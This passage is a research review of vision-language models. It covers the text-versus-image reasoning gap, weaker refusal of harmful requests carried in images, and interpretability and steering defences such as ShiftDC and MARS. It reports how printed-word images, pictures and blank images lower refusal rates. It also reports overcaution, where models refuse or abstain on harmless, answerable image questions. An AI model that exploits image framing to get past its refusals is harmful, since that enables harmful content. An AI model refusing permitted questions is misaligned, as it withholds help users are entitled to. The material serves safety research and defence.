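| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 608 | 579 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 949 | 985 | 75.5 | 70.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the most extreme collapse in Sun and colleagues' test, wrote slightly more for images here but still lost 4.7 points. It lost 63 points on GSM8K when it wasn't asked to reason. The two tests used different problems as well as different prompts, but short answers probably explain most of the 63-point loss, and something else must explain the 4.7-point loss.

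The models in REST were also asked to reason step by step, and several still had large gaps between text and image accuracy. On GSM-Symbolic, Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4 percent with text and 50.5 percent with images, while Gemma-3-4B scored 82.2 and 67.4 percent. Van Sprang and colleagues didn't compare output lengths, so these models may have written less for images despite the request. They also limited responses on these problems to 1,024 tokens and counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so some of the gap may come from unfinished or badly formatted solutions.

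Reasoning of the same length can still be worse. In one example from Lau and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the values of x for which

f(x) = (2 − x) / log(2 − log(x − 2))

is defined, with logarithms to base 10. With both text and image, the model correctly found that x must lie between 2 and 102. With text, it also noticed that the denominator is zero at x = 12 and excluded that value. With the image, it wrote a long solution and tested numbers near both ends of the range, but never checked whether the denominator could be zero. A single example could be chance, since the model's output varies somewhat between runs.

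Lau and colleagues also improved accuracy on images without making the outputs longer. In their main method, the model wrote eight solutions to each printed problem, and training raised the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average. The score depended mostly on the final answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of MATH-500 problems rose to 82.4 percent, while its average output fell from 985 to 889 tokens.

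Part of this gain did not require training on images. Training on the same problems as text raised the model's accuracy on images to 79.3 percent, almost three quarters of the full improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, training on text added only 0.2 points, while training on images added 6.5. Lau and colleagues compare the trained models' scores on images with the untrained models' scores on text, so a gap between images and text could remain if training also improved the text scores.

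### Looking for the suppression inside the model

Lau and colleagues looked for signs that images activate a model's reasoning less than text does. They gave the model text problems with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, recorded the activations at the last token in every layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The main directions in which these differences vary form what they call the reasoning subspace. For an image, they then measured how much of the activation h lies in that subspace:

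activation = |Ph| / |h|

P projects h onto the subspace, so the result is 0 if h lies entirely outside it and 1 if h lies entirely inside. On images of MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.315 before training and 0.377 after the main method, but only 0.317 after training on its own text solutions. Before training, higher values correlated with correct answers (0.43).

This result compares trained and untrained models on images, so it doesn't establish that images suppress reasoning. To show that, the measure would have to be lower for images than for the same problems as text. The subspace may also partly encode the wording of the two instructions. Easier problems could produce both higher values and more correct answers, which would explain the correlation. Training on text solutions raised accuracy by 6.2 points while barely changing the measure, so a model can improve considerably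 with little change in the measure.

Activation patching gives stronger evidence about where the problem lies. Lau and colleagues took the visual representations from the trained Qwen3-VL-8B and inserted them into the untrained model before it began its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 images rose from 70.9 to 75.2 percent, more than a third of the gain from training. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same patch raised it from 59.2 to 63.4 percent. As with Sun and colleagues' encoder training, the untrained language model did better when it received different visual vectors.

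Both models were already writing long solutions to printed problems before the patching, so the better vectors must have improved the content of the reasoning or the reading of the problem, rather than just making the models reason. To test whether images suppress reasoning, researchers could compute a difference-of-means direction from short to long answers on text questions, then add it while the model answers a question given as an image. If the model then writes a full solution, the image had probably left it in a short-answer state.

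### Models trained to reason at length

If short answers caused the whole gap, reasoning models should have no gap, because they write long solutions by default. Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures in 73 GSM8K problems, using about six pictures per problem. Accuracy fell from 90.4 to 57.5 percent for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B, and still fell from 97.3 to 75.3 percent for the Thinking version. Some of this loss must come from failing to recognise the pictures, which longer reasoning can't always fix. But the Thinking version also lost more than the ordinary version on Wang and colleagues' printed questions.

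Some reasoning models instead write more when the question is an image. *VisionPulse* (2026) describes models whose reasoning was longer because they wrote about irrelevant details, such as the handle and colour of a door. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 32.1 percent of a sample of 1,000 questions without its usual reasoning. Whether image input shortens responses therefore depends on how developers trained the model.

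Written reasoning can also make answers worse. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer. Short written reasoning often lowered the accuracy of open models. With meaningless filler of the same length instead, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering, so the drop came from what the models wrote, not from the extra length. If a model wrongly writes that the chair is closer than the table, its answer tends to repeat the error.

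The strongest closed models rely less on the text they have already written. When the researchers swapped in an image that contradicted that text, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max and two other models answered from their text. Asking for written reasoning is therefore a safer remedy for printed arithmetic, where models usually copy the numbers correctly, than for questions about what a scene looks like.

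### Short answers in visual training data

Sun and colleagues suggest that models give short answers to image questions because of their training. Datasets for visual question answering typically pair a photograph and a question such as "What colour is the bus?" with an answer of one or two words. A model trained on millions of these examples may learn to answer briefly whenever the input contains an image, even if the image contains a word problem that needs several steps.

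Sun and colleagues didn't test this. The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same images and questions, one with short answers and one with full explanations, and compare their responses to word problems shown as images. Self-distillation shows that training on a few thousand long answers can change the behaviour, but that would be just as possible if the behaviour had another cause.

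There is some indirect evidence that images trigger learned kinds of response. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) tested models on photographs with a question printed inside them and no typed prompt. The models often described the photograph instead of answering the question. Two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, needed a typed instruction to answer the question in the image. Image descriptions are also common in training data, so this fits the idea of a learned habit, although the habit here is to describe the image rather than to answer briefly.

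If short-answer datasets caused the effect, it should be strongest when a prompt looks like those datasets, with an image and a typed instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fits this prediction, because it solved nearly all the GSM8K problems when the whole prompt was an image but very few when Sun and colleagues typed the instruction. But typing the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 30.7 to 39.6 percent, contrary to the prediction.

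## Why harmful requests are refused less often when an image carries them

Developers often build a vision-language model by adding vision to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. Its refusals may not extend to images. Most tested models refuse harmful content less often when it is in an image, though the size of the gap and the kind of image that produces it vary widely.

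### The gap in older and newer models

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested five open models released in 2023 and early 2024 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of requests in 13 categories, provided both as text and with images. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse.

| Model | Text | Picture | Printed words |
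|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 45.4 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 37.8 | 60.5 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2 | 49.3 | 74.4 |

Images of printed words raised the rate by 19 to 25 points. Pictures lowered the rate in three of the five models, although Zou and colleagues write that pictures raised it slightly.

The averages include five categories, such as legal and financial advice, in which the models rarely refuse requests in any form. In the other eight, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 22 percent of requests as text, 18 percent with pictures and 53 percent as images of printed words. The scoring also counts every response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the model misunderstood the image and described it harmlessly. The figures for images therefore probably overstate the harm.

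Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models from 2025 and 2026 on 472 harmful requests. They presented the requests as typed text, and also with the harmful content in an image and a neutral typed instruction. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of seven models refused.

| Model | Typed text | Printed words | Picture |
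|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

Most of these models refused requests printed in an image almost as often as typed ones, or more often. The larger gap was now between typed requests and pictures. But a picture of a harmful scene is less specific than a sentence asking for something harmful, and a model can sometimes respond to it with harmless advice. Li and colleagues also chose requests that models consistently refused as text, which raises the refusal rates for text and makes some drop likely in any other form.

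Developers' own reports on the newest closed models don't allow the same comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests that combine text and images, but it has no matching text-only test. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro of +0.10 percent in text safety and −0.33 percent in image safety, but these figures don't measure the gap between text and image safety in either version. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 92.14 percent of the items in a multimodal benchmark, with Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8 well behind, but the report's text and image benchmarks contain different requests.

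### Probes on captioned pairs

To find out why images weaken refusal, Zou and colleagues examined the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They made a text version of each request by replacing its image with a caption. They had the model being tested write each caption, and showed it the request so that the caption would include the relevant details. The two versions therefore differed mainly in whether part of the content was an image or text.

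The unsafe set contained 160 requests from the eight clearly harmful categories, and the safe set contained 160 ordinary requests from LLaVA's training data. Each request in both sets came with the same three kinds of image. At each layer, Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90 percent accurate on text. Probes trained and tested on the image versions were only about 65 percent accurate.

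Zou and colleagues also tested the text-trained probes on the image versions of the requests. The probes labelled about 95 percent of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70 percent of the unsafe ones. The researchers call this "safety perception distortion", meaning that adding an image moves a request's activation toward those of safe text.

Such a shift can't explain both results. If every image moved the activation by the same amount, the safe and unsafe requests would stay as far apart as before, and a probe trained on images would separate them as well as one trained on text. The drop to 65 percent suggests that images also convey less of the difference between safe and unsafe requests, at least in a form a linear probe can detect at the last token.

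The safe and unsafe requests also came from different collections, so a probe could reach 90 percent on text partly by learning differences in topic or style. The same problem affects the direction that Zou and colleagues computed next.

### The safety shift and the shift caused by images

Zou and colleagues defined two differences of means at each layer:

s = average(safe text) − average(unsafe text)

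m = average(unsafe requests with images) − average(unsafe text)

The vector s is the safety shift, which leads from unsafe text to safe text. The vector m is the modality-induced shift, which leads from the captioned versions of the unsafe requests to the versions with images. The cosine between them is:

cos(m, s) = m·s / (|m| |s|)

Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (1, 2) for unsafe text, (5, 2) for safe text and (4, 6) for unsafe requests with images. Then s, the shift from unsafe to safe text, is (4, 0), and m, the shift from unsafe text to unsafe requests with images, is (3, 4). Their lengths are 4 and 5, so the cosine is (3·4 + 4·0)/(5·4) = 0.6. The images move the average three quarters of the way toward safe text along s, and also 4 units perpendicular to s. A much smaller shift of (0.3, 0.4) would have the same cosine, so the cosine doesn't measure how far toward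 safe text the images move the average.

Zou and colleagues then divided the unsafe requests with images into those the model had answered and those it had refused. The cosine was above 0.7 for the answered requests and below 0.2 for the refused ones. This fits their explanation, but the decision to answer could also be what raises the cosine. The model may already have computed much of that decision by the last token of the prompt, which would bring the activation closer to those of safe requests.

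### What a blank image does

An image might weaken refusal through what it shows or simply by being there. To separate these possibilities, Zou and colleagues added a blank image to each unsafe text request. The cosine was still positive and the models still answered some of the requests, so they conclude that the shift comes from the visual modality itself. The positive cosine supports this, but the answered requests are weaker evidence because these models also answer some harmful requests without an image.

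In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the same requests with and without a blank image in a wider range of models. With sets of 100 harmful requests, the blank image raised the share that Pixtral-12B answered harmfully from 48 to 81 percent. It raised the share by 39 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models Zou and colleagues examined. But it lowered the share from 18 percent to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 11 to 5 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and made little difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

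A blank image can therefore make a model less or more likely to refuse, and in some models it also increases refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The shift toward "safe" activations that Zou and colleagues describe doesn't occur in every model, and may be limited to models such as LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues could not examine the closed models' activations, so they don't know whether a blank image shifts them in the opposite direction or affects refusal in some other way.

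### Correcting the shift with ShiftDC

Zou and colleagues used the two shifts to build a correction called ShiftDC, which needs no training. For each request with an image, the model first writes a caption. It then processes the captioned version, and ShiftDC uses the resulting activation to correct the one for the image:

h′ = h(image) − [(h(image) − h(caption))·s / |s|²] s

The term after the minus sign is the component of the image's shift along s. In the two-dimensional example, where the activation is (4, 6) for the image version and (1, 2) for the caption version, that component is (3, 0) and the corrected activation is (1, 6). The correction removes the shift toward safe text but keeps the 4-unit shift in the second dimension, which may contain visual details the model needs to answer.

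With images of printed words, the share of requests not refused was 60.5 to 74.4 percent, depending on the model. ShiftDC lowered it to 32.1 to 45.4 percent, and each model's new rate was below its rate for the benchmark's text requests. The correction worked best when it started in the middle layers and worst when it started at the first layer. Correcting only the last ten layers also worked poorly.

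ShiftDC barely affected performance on ordinary tasks. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the four models tested lost at most 1.2 points. On three sets of harmless requests, the share that models wrongly classified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

These results show that the position along s affects refusal, which the probes alone could not. They don't show that a uniform shift causes the gap, because ShiftDC removes a different amount for each request. Taking the dot product of both sides of the formula with s gives

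h′·s = h(caption)·s

so the corrected activation always has the same position along s as the caption's. In effect, ShiftDC replaces the image's safety reading with the caption's. It would work equally well if the image had not shifted the activation in a consistent direction but had just failed to indicate that the request was unsafe.

Replacing the image with its caption, without any correction, produced most of the benefit of ShiftDC. For images with printed words, the share of harmful requests not refused was only 2 to 4 points higher than with ShiftDC. But the models lost 3.4 to 10.6 points on MM-Vet because they no longer had the image. ShiftDC's main advantage over captions is therefore that it preserves visual information.

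Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, point out that a caption can omit the details that make an image harmful. Instead of using captions, their method reduces the weight of individual visual tokens until the activation moves toward refusal, with a penalty for changing the activation too much. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the activations for harmful requests could be moved much further than those for harmless ones.

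### Forgetting and text-only safety training

One explanation for the gap is that models forget their safety training while they learn to process images. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) describes this loss of safety during fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting. If forgetting were the main cause, a vision-language model should also refuse harmful text less often than the language model it was built from.

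Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images in seven categories, including weapons, blood and pornography, and generated a caption for each one. They then asked the models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. The table shows the percentage of responses that were not harmful, averaged over the seven categories.

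| Vision-language model | Original language model, text | Vision-language model, text | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

Training on images lowered refusal rates for text by at most 1.3 points, so forgetting can't explain the near-zero rates for images. But the test exaggerates the safety problem, because its categories also include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and describing a photograph of a knife is usually harmless. Describing photographs is also one of the main things these models learn during visual training, which may partly explain the near-zero rates.

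A second explanation is that the models learned to refuse only the kinds of request that appeared in their safety training, which for these three was almost entirely text. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure when the form of the answer changes instead of the input. The study gave five models harmful requests that asked for either a written answer or the location of something in an image, as a point or a box. Across 15,401 matched pairs, the models refused requests for a location 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. The input was nearly the same in both versions, so refusal rates can differ without any change from text to images.

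The third explanation is that a language model learns to refuse inputs made of vectors from its embedding table, while an image encoder can produce vectors unlike any in that table. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting visual tokens to the vectors of vocabulary words made unsafe responses much rarer. But the conversion also discards visual detail, so unsafe responses may have become rarer partly because the model could no longer identify what the images showed.

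The second and third explanations can both be true, because leaving images out of safety training may make image vectors unfamiliar to the refusal mechanism. But they suggest different remedies. If unfamiliar vectors are the problem, making image vectors more like text vectors should improve refusal even without safety training on images.

### Making image activations more like text

Xu and colleagues tested this remedy. They first looked for the layers where refusal of text begins, using the logit lens at the last token to find the first layer at which an apology such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. They then blocked attention to the harmful words five layers at a time, and refusal fell most when the blocked layers included the ones they had identified.

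At those layers, images and their captions had a low cosine similarity. Xu and colleagues added the average of the caption's activations to every visual token, which increased refusals of harmful images, most of all at the same layers. But the added vector contains information from the harmful caption, so the refusal mechanism may have responded to that information rather than to better alignment between the image and text. Adding the average of a harmless caption's activations would move the visual tokens toward text without adding that information, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a control.

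Their training experiment provides better evidence. They trained a new model on the same images as LLaVA-1.5 but added a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the average activations of an image and its caption at every layer. The training included no examples of refusing harmful images. The resulting model avoided a harmful response to images in 21.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. This is still well below the language model's 33.8 percent with text.

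During testing, the new model also received a related text that a search system had retrieved for each image. The search database contained 5,000 harmful texts, some of which could have triggered refusals. Xu and colleagues checked this by giving retrieved texts to LLaVA-1.5, which improved little. Even without retrieved text, their own model did better than LLaVA-1.5, so the training accounts for at least part of the improvement.

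This resembles the experiment that van Sprang and colleagues proposed for inconsistent answers. Training that brought images closer to their captions also improved refusal, which is more direct evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. But the added loss compared each image with its own caption, so it may have taught the model to extract more of the image's meaning. Refusal could have improved for that reason rather than because the distance between image and caption shrank.

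### Safety neurons for text and images

If images fail to trigger refusal, the model may lack a refusal mechanism for images, or it may have a single mechanism that responds mainly to text. Li and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for refusal in their ten models. They used linear probes to find neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe ones that it answered. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and measured how much the probability of a refusal fell. They kept a neuron only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one is disabled, they disabled all the neurons they had found and repeated the search, for up to three rounds.

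This search found 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text, but only 0 to 9 for harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusal of harmful typed requests by an average of 43 points, and refusal of harmful pictures with a neutral instruction by 20 points. Disabling the visual neurons had no consistent effect on new pictures, and sometimes increased refusal. Refusal of pictures thus depends partly on the neurons that control refusal of text. The results were similar in adapter models and in models that their developers describe as natively multimodal, so training on images from the start doesn't seem to produce separate neurons for refusing them.

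The search may have been less sensitive for pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 random directions from the activations lowered refusal of pictures by 25 points but refusal of text by only 3. If almost any disturbance affects refusal of pictures, the control neurons will also have larger effects, and fewer visual neurons will stand out from them.

Li and colleagues also conclude that text safety occupies about five directions in the activations and visual safety at least 50. Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't support this well. Removing the one direction that best separated harmful from safe pictures lowered refusal by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random direction. Removing 50 such directions lowered it by 53 points, compared with 25 for random ones. After subtracting the random effect, the drop is 25 points with one direction and 28 with 50, so the first direction accounts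 for nearly all of the remaining effect. For text, removing five directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, which leaves most of the refusal mechanism unexplained.

Other studies found neurons that text and images share. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports moderate overlap between the neurons for image risks and text risks in a Qwen model. *SafeNexus* (2026) selects neurons that appear in the safety sets of every input type. Disabling them weakened refusal across input types far more than disabling the same number of random neurons. Both results fit Li and colleagues' finding that disabling text neurons also reduces refusal of pictures.

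Training shared neurons could also help close the gap. *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses English safety data to train only the neurons that respond to both visual and textual risks, and reports that the improvement carries over to other languages and to images.

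## How far refusal learned from text works on images

The neuron experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that pictures do engage the refusal mechanism a model learned from text, but only weakly. In the same study, InternVL3.5-8B refused 91.5 percent of harmful pictures when the typed text was a harmful request, 57.8 percent when it was the neutral instruction, and 5.5 percent when it was an unrelated harmless question. So the model can refuse when a picture is present, but its decision depends heavily on the typed words.

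D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) ran a more direct test in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They computed a refusal direction from text alone and checked whether it separates harmful images from harmless ones.

### Applying a text direction to images

They gave each model 100 ordinary and 100 harmful instructions as text, then kept the ordinary ones it answered and the harmful ones it refused. They computed a refusal direction for each layer from the activations at each prompt's last token, and scaled it to length 1 to get d.

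They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images, and changed the activation h at one layer at a time:

h′ = h + α(h·d)d

Setting α = 1 doubles the component of h along d, which pushes the model towards refusing if the component is positive and towards answering if it is negative. Because d comes from refusals, a positive push can be expected to cause them. To be useful, the change must make the model refuse unsafe images more than safe ones, which requires the two kinds of image to differ along d.

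In Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B, steering made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones in most layers. A direction computed without images therefore contains some information about which images are harmful. But steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4 percent of the safe queries, although it refuses almost none without steering. Increasing α didn't solve the problem, because Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 then refused more safe images as well as more unsafe ones, and Gemma 3 became less safe at α = 2.

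### The component that all images share

To find out why safe images were refused, D'Incà and colleagues defined a separation score for each layer:

Sep = average cos(h, d) for unsafe images − average cos(h, d) for safe images

The score was low in all three models and close to zero in Gemma 3, where safe images also had a clearly positive cosine with d. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that the activations for all images share a large component that points towards refusal and hides the difference between safe and unsafe images. They estimated this component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no content to refuse, and subtracted it from every image's activation.

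Suppose the refusal direction d is (1, 0), an unsafe image has the activation (11, 6) and a safe one has (9, 6). Their cosines with d are 0.88 and 0.83, so the separation score is only 0.05. Steering with α = 1 adds 11 units of refusal to the first and 9 to the second, which may be enough to make the model refuse both. If the coloured images average (10, 5), subtracting that average from both activations leaves (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The cosines become 0.71 and −0.71, the score rises to 1.41, and steering pushes only the unsafe image towards refusal.

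The subtraction moves the zero point to between the safe and unsafe images, which matters because the steering formula pushes the model towards refusal for any value above zero. Both images shift by the same amount, so they are still 2 units apart along d, and re-centring adds no information about safety.

### Gains and costs of re-centring

The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), steers only when the re-centred activation has a positive component along d. It then moves the activation along d by the distance to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused and one for answered instructions. If two images are equally far from the nearer average, MARS therefore moves their activations by the same amount, even if one has a much larger component along d. MARS chooses the layer using text examples and steers only the first generated token. The table shows the percentage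 of images that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Safe, unsteered | Unsafe, unsteered | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS | Safe, without re-centring | Unsafe, without re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 18.2 | 1.3 | 43.3 | 4.0 | 26.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 68.1 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 | 97.9 |
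| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 5.3 | 66.4 |

The diagnosis fits Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 well, since they refused most safe images without re-centring, but it fits the two Qwen models less well. Qwen3-VL's refusal rates for unsafe and safe images were 83 percentage points apart without re-centring and 76 points apart with it. In both Qwen models, re-centring mainly reduced refusals of both kinds of image.

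MARS also raised refusal rates when the typed prompt looked harmless. InternVL3.5 refused 76.6 percent of a set of harmful pictures when the typed request was also harmful, but only 16.7 percent when it was neutral. With MARS, it refused 88.3 percent with the neutral request. On harmful videos with harmless-looking prompts, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8 to 88.2 percent, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent. Even LLaVA 1.5, which refused only a third of the harmful text instructions, had a usable direction, and its refusal rate on unsafe images rose by 28 percentage points.

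Steering lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU from 50.8 to 38.2 percent, while the other four models' scores changed by at most 0.1 points. D'Incà and colleagues attribute Qwen3.5's loss to over-refusal, yet the model refused only 0.6 percent of the safe images in the captioning test. A low refusal rate for captions is evidently a poor predictor of how steering affects harder questions.

### Whether images push towards refusal or away from it

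Zou and colleagues found that images move activations towards those of safe text, while D'Incà and colleagues found that images point towards refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) supports Zou and colleagues' finding. It measured how adding a harmless image changes the activation for a harmful prompt, at three layers in each of five models.

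| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-1.5 (two sizes), Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral |
| Typed prompt | Harmful request | Request for a caption | Harmful prompt that the model refuses as text |
| Activation compared with | Same request with a caption | Zero | Same prompt without an image |
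| Direction comes from | Safe and unsafe text | Answered and refused text | Answered and refused text |
| Image effect | Towards safe | Towards refusal | Towards compliance |

Yin and colleagues don't make clear whether their text direction points towards refusal or compliance. Subtracting it raised the refusal rate in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer and left the rate unchanged in the other two, so the direction must point towards compliance. The shift caused by images had a positive cosine with this direction in all 15 combinations, with an average of 0.35.

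Zou and colleagues and D'Incà and colleagues measured from different reference points, which can explain much of their disagreement. Both studies used the prompt's last token, so token position can't explain it. Suppose that, on an axis where higher numbers mean more refusal, safe text averages 10, unsafe text averages 20, and an unsafe request with an image is at 14. The image has moved the request 6 units from the unsafe average towards safe text, which fits the shift Zou and colleagues found. But 14 is still above zero, which fits the positive component along the refusal direction that D'Incà and colleagues found, so both results could hold in the same model.

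The same numbers could explain why steering caused so many refusals of safe images. Steering would double the image's value from 14 to 28, well beyond the average for unsafe text, even though the image started closer to safe text. It would also move safe text from 10 to 20, so applying the steering formula to harmless text would show how much of the over-refusal is specific to images.

The direction of the shift may also differ between models. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer more harmful requests, which fits the activation results for that model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models D'Incà and colleagues studied, a blank image had the opposite effect on harmless but sensitive requests. The model refused 54 percent of them as text and 73 to 86 percent with a blank image, depending on the image's size. Padding the text to the same number of tokens didn't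 raise refusals, so the longer input wasn't the cause. Comparing Qwen3-VL's activations on the same text with and without the blank image would show whether the image moves them towards refusal.

Yin and colleagues chose prompts that the models always refused as text, so adding an image could change the outcome only by making a model comply. The average shift that images caused in the models' activations may therefore look more like a move towards compliance than it would with a mixed set of prompts. The choice of prompts also affects what their intervention can show. Subtracting the average image shift from the activation at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the refusal rate from 16 to 62 percent, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 16 percent. But subtracting the image shift brings the activation closer to its value without the image, which always led to refusal,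 so the experiment doesn't isolate the part of the shift that affects safety.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two other runs with the same layer and strength gave refusal rates of only 35 and 33 percent. Yin and colleagues counted refusals by searching the responses for standard phrases. When a language model judged the responses instead, 81 to 95 percent of the requests with images already counted as refused, and the average gain across all models and layers shrank from 41 percentage points to 8.

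The reference point doesn't explain why unsteered models refuse so few safe images if their representations point towards refusal. Later layers may have learned to compensate for a component that every image shares. Or the decision to refuse may depend on where an image lies relative to other images, which would fit the success of re-centring. Zou and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless requests regardless of how the model responded, so it may partly represent harmfulness instead of refusal. Projecting text, captions, blank images and photographs onto both directions in one model would help distinguish these possibilities.

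### Refusing questions about harmless images

A refusal mechanism can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63 percent of harmless but sensitive requests when a blank image was attached, compared with 12 percent without the image. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12 to 46 percent. Neither model refused ordinary instructions more often with the image, so the image seems to have lowered the threshold for refusing sensitive ones.

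Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied refusal to answer ordinary questions about photographs. They told three models to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain unless the image clearly showed the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate rose from zero to 32 percent on VQAv2 and 28 percent on GQA, two sets of questions about photographs, and to 56 percent on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present. When asked where a bus was, for example, it answered "On the street" by default and "Not visible" with the cautious instruction.

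Gupta and Chakraborty blurred the image to test whether the models still used it when they abstained, and measured how much the logit of the response's first token changed. The blur changed this logit for abstentions as well as answers. The first token of "Not visible" is "Not", so the result shows that the image influences the abstention, but not that the model still encodes an answer such as "on the street".

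Their intervention is more informative. They took the mean activation for abstentions minus the mean for answers, both with the cautious instruction, and subtracted this difference from the activations while the models responded. The table shows percentages of all questions before and after the subtraction.

| Model and test | Correct, before | Abstained, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Abstained, after | Wrong, after |
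|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQAv2 | 63 | 32 | 5 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53 | 28 | 19 | 63 | 5 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41 | 56 | 3 | 68 | 1 | 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQAv2 | 34 | 44 | 22 | 39 | 33 | 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 | 40 | 27 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 | 36 | 9 | 85 | 10 | 5 |

On VQAv2, most of the answers that Qwen3-VL had withheld were correct, so it must still have had the visual information it needed. On POPE, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by 30, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Either many of the abstentions were justified or the intervention damaged the answers. Phi-3-Vision's POPE results are much better evidence of withheld knowledge, because correct answers rose by 30 points while wrong answers fell.

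Adding the direction instead of removing it raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate on VQAv2 from 32 to 45 percent. The direction therefore affects whether the model answers, but it may not be the one that controls refusal of harmful requests. Gupta and Chakraborty computed it from harmless questions and instructed the models to abstain when unsure, so the direction could represent uncertainty or compliance with that instruction. Removing a refusal direction computed from harmful text would test whether abstention and refusal of harmful requests share a mechanism.

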